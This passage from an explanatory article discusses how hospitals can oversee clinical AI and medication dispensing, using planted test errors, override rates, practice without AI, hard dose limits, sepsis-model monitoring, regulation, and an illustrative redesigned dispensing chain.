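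A hospital needs a fair number of test errors to estimate how often its staff catch mistakes. If a pharmacist catches 16 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. With 240 test errors spread over a department and a year, the margin of error shrinks to about five percentage points. It makes more sense to use the results to judge the department than to rank individuals, because people who are ranked might start looking for tests and neglect real orders.

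Override rates are easier to collect. *SimClinician* (2025) argues that decision support should be judged by how clinicians accept, reject or defer its advice as well as by its accuracy. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor catches half of its errors, she should override it about five times in 200 cases. No overrides in 200 cases is probably a bad sign, because that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

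A normal override rate is harder to interpret, because the doctor might have rejected five correct AI answers and accepted all ten wrong ones. Somebody therefore has to check whether the doctor and the AI were right in a sample of cases, including some where they agreed.

### Practising without AI

None of these measures helps if the reviewer can no longer recognise a correct answer. To address this, specialists from Moorfields Eye Hospital, University College London, Lufthansa's flight safety department and other institutions suggested in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (January 2026) that practising clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI. They also suggested quotas of cases without AI, unannounced breaks from it, and simulations in which it fails.

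The paper bases the idea on pilots, who lost some of their manual skill as autopilots took over. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that pilots "have to maintain manual flying skills during routine flights". The paper makes the weaker claim that airlines actively encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. Simulator training is compulsory, and the European Union requires 48 hours of it every three years, or about two working days a year. The paper gives no equivalent figure for doctors, in hours or cases, and doesn't test whether the practice would preserve their skills.

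Manual practice gives pilots quick feedback that many clinicians don't get when they practise unassisted. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on her instruments within seconds, but a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, so she could repeat the same mistake throughout her unassisted practice. She would learn more from reading old mammograms with known outcomes. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* presents it as a rare example of such testing.

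Practising without AI may also harm patients. Suppose two radiologists read 250 of a clinic's 5,000 yearly mammograms without AI. Based on MASAI's figures, they would find about one fewer cancer every three years. They can avoid this loss by recording their own readings before turning the AI on. To do the same, an endoscopist would have to examine the bowel again, which takes longer and is harder on the patient.

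The Polish colonoscopy study gives little support to the proposal for regular unassisted practice. After the AI software was introduced, its endoscopists still did nearly half of their procedures without it, far more than any likely quota, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If they lost skill, regular practice did not prevent it, and if the fall came from a change in patients, the study is no evidence that they needed the practice. Either way, a hospital should test unassisted performance before deciding how much practice to require.

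Aviation also limits when pilots may use automation, and this may be the more useful lesson. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds a set limit. A hospital could similarly block an AI tool for kinds of patients it wasn't tested on, such as young children. The software can enforce that rule without anyone having to remember it.

### Limits that don't depend on the AI

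A hard limit blocks an action whatever the AI recommends and however busy the staff are. Examples are the circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 and the fixed maximum rate on some infusion pumps, which a nurse cannot exceed. ISMP considers such barriers stronger than a manual double check, and also prefers barcode scanning for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. But a scan confirms only that the dose matches the order, as the case of the 38½ tablets showed.

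A dose limit has to use information that the AI or the order can't change. If a program calculates a child's maximum dose from a recorded weight that is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. A fixed maximum for the drug avoids that problem, but it can miss a double dose for a small child, because that may still be less than a normal adult dose.

Hospitals also have to set limits high enough that they rarely block a correct order. In a hospital that gives 3,000 doses a day, a limit that wrongly stopped one in 5,000 would block about four correct doses a week, and staff could review each one properly. If it wrongly stopped one in 50, it would block 60 a day, and staff would demand a quick way to override it and soon dismiss it as they do other warnings.

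### Failures that no single patient reveals

Hard limits catch extreme actions, and clinicians can catch some errors that look wrong for their patient. Neither safeguard would have revealed the Epic Sepsis Model's problems. In the 2021 test, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and most of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, the area under its curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss would have a 50% chance.

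Suppose 70 patients develop sepsis in 1,000 hospital stays (invented figures). At the rates measured in 2021, the model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alerts. A doctor who is used to false alarms is unlikely to be troubled by another one, and a doctor who diagnoses sepsis in a patient the model did not flag has no reason to think about the model. The hospital would notice the failure only if someone listed all 70 patients and checked which ones the model had flagged.

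Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This addresses one likely cause of failure, a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those the hospital treats, but it doesn't show how well the new version works at that hospital. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, more advisory programs can also reach hospitals without the agency's review, which leaves more of the testing to the hospitals.

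A hospital can start by running a new tool with its output hidden from clinicians and comparing the results with what happened to the patients. It should do this again after a major update. Once the tool is in use, the hospital has to keep looking for cases the tool misses. If software normally flags 90% of cancers, it should flag between about 84 and 96 of 100 confirmed cancers. A count of 80 would be reason to investigate. *Flight rules for clinical AI* points out that cases clinicians handle without AI provide a baseline for detecting a decline in the performance of either the software or the clinicians.

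The hospital also has to compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, because averages can hide a failure that affects one group, as they did with the spending algorithm. Small hospitals may see too few cases for this and would need to pool their data with other hospitals.

### What hospitals have to do

Most of this monitoring is still voluntary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes guidance from the World Health Organization that emphasises managing risk throughout a system's life and involving qualified professionals in its use. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but not until August 2028 for most medical devices that contain AI.

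In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI. It advises hospitals to set up governance, test tools locally, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events. Hospitals did not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

Making such guidance compulsory would help only if inspectors looked beyond the paperwork. The children's hospital in Sydney had a written policy that explained independent checking step by step, but nurses followed it for only 1% of doses. An inspector who read the policy and counted signatures would have found compliance above 90%, and would have learned more by watching nurses check 20 doses. For an AI tool, the inspector could ask for the hospital's latest count of missed cases, its results on planted errors, and the name of the person who can switch the tool off.

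### A dispensing chain, redesigned

The following redesign is an illustration with invented thresholds. It assumes a hospital that gives 3,000 doses a day. Software suggests each dose, a robot packs most doses, and nurses currently have to double-check 2,000 of them.

| Stage | What a person checks | Hard limit | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The doctor confirms the total dose and the number of tablets | A fixed maximum single dose for each drug; weights in kilograms only | A daily test order above the maximum gets through: the robot accepts no orders |
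| Pharmacy review | For the 150 riskiest orders, a pharmacist writes down the dose she expects before seeing the order | The order stays locked until she has done so | Pharmacists catch fewer than 40 of the last 50 test errors: a second pharmacist reviews risky orders |
| Filling the robot | Two people separately identify the tablets in each refilled canister | The canister opens only if its barcode matches the drug's | One wrong tablet: the robot stops, and wards return every packet from that canister |
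| Packing | Nobody | The robot packs no more than six tablets for one dose | Two miscounts in a month: the robot stops |
| Bedside | The nurse compares the dose with the usual maximum, shown beside it | The scanner rejects the wrong patient or packet | A nurse has a doubt: the dose waits for a pharmacist who did not approve the order |

The order software would reject the 2013 order for 6,160 milligrams, and if somebody lifted that limit, the robot would still stop at the seventh tablet. The limits use different measures and are in different systems, so one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. To lift either limit for a patient who needs a large dose, a doctor and a pharmacist would each enter the total dose without seeing the other's figure.

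It is harder to catch a weight in pounds that was entered as kilograms. A child who weighs 20 kilograms would be recorded as weighing 44, and the doubled dose might still be below every fixed maximum. The redesign needs one more rule, which locks weight-based orders if the new weight differs by more than 20% from the last one or from what is usual for the child's age. A nurse would then weigh the child again. The pharmacist would also have to estimate the dose from the child's age, because using the recorded weight would repeat the error.

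People check the robot's canisters twice because one filling mistake can affect hundreds of doses. Nobody checks the packing, because the robot counts better than people do and a person watching it would soon stop paying attention.

The present double checks take about 213 nursing hours a day, based on the 6.4 minutes per check measured in Sydney. The redesign would keep them only for the 200 most dangerous doses, which would take about 21 hours. The pharmacists' estimates and 40 canister checks would add about 13 hours, assuming four minutes per estimate and five per canister check. That would free almost 180 hours a day, though the hospital would need some of that time for testing and practice. The saving is worthwhile only if the 1,800 abandoned checks were preventing few errors, so the hospital should drop them on a few wards first and have observers count errors before and after.

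To measure how well its staff catch errors, the hospital inserts 200 test errors a year into orders for invented patients, which the robot is programmed not to pack. Suppose pharmacists miss 30 of them. The hospital then gives those 30 to nurses in a simulation, and the nurses catch 12. The other 18, or 9% of the 200, would have passed both checks. If the hospital had instead tested the nurses on a general set of errors and found that they caught 70%, it would have expected them to miss only 9 of the 30, or 4.5% of the 200.

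The threshold of 40 out of 50 is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines in performance. A batch of 50 will set off a false alarm less than 1% of the time if pharmacists catch 90% of errors, and a batch will reveal the decline about nine times out of ten if they have slipped to 70%. Every three months, the pharmacists also calculate 20 doses without software and then see the correct answers, so the hospital would notice a loss of skill before it needed them to work by hand.

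The pharmacist on duty can stop the robot without asking anyone, but to restart it she needs agreement from someone who is not responsible for the pharmacy's budget.
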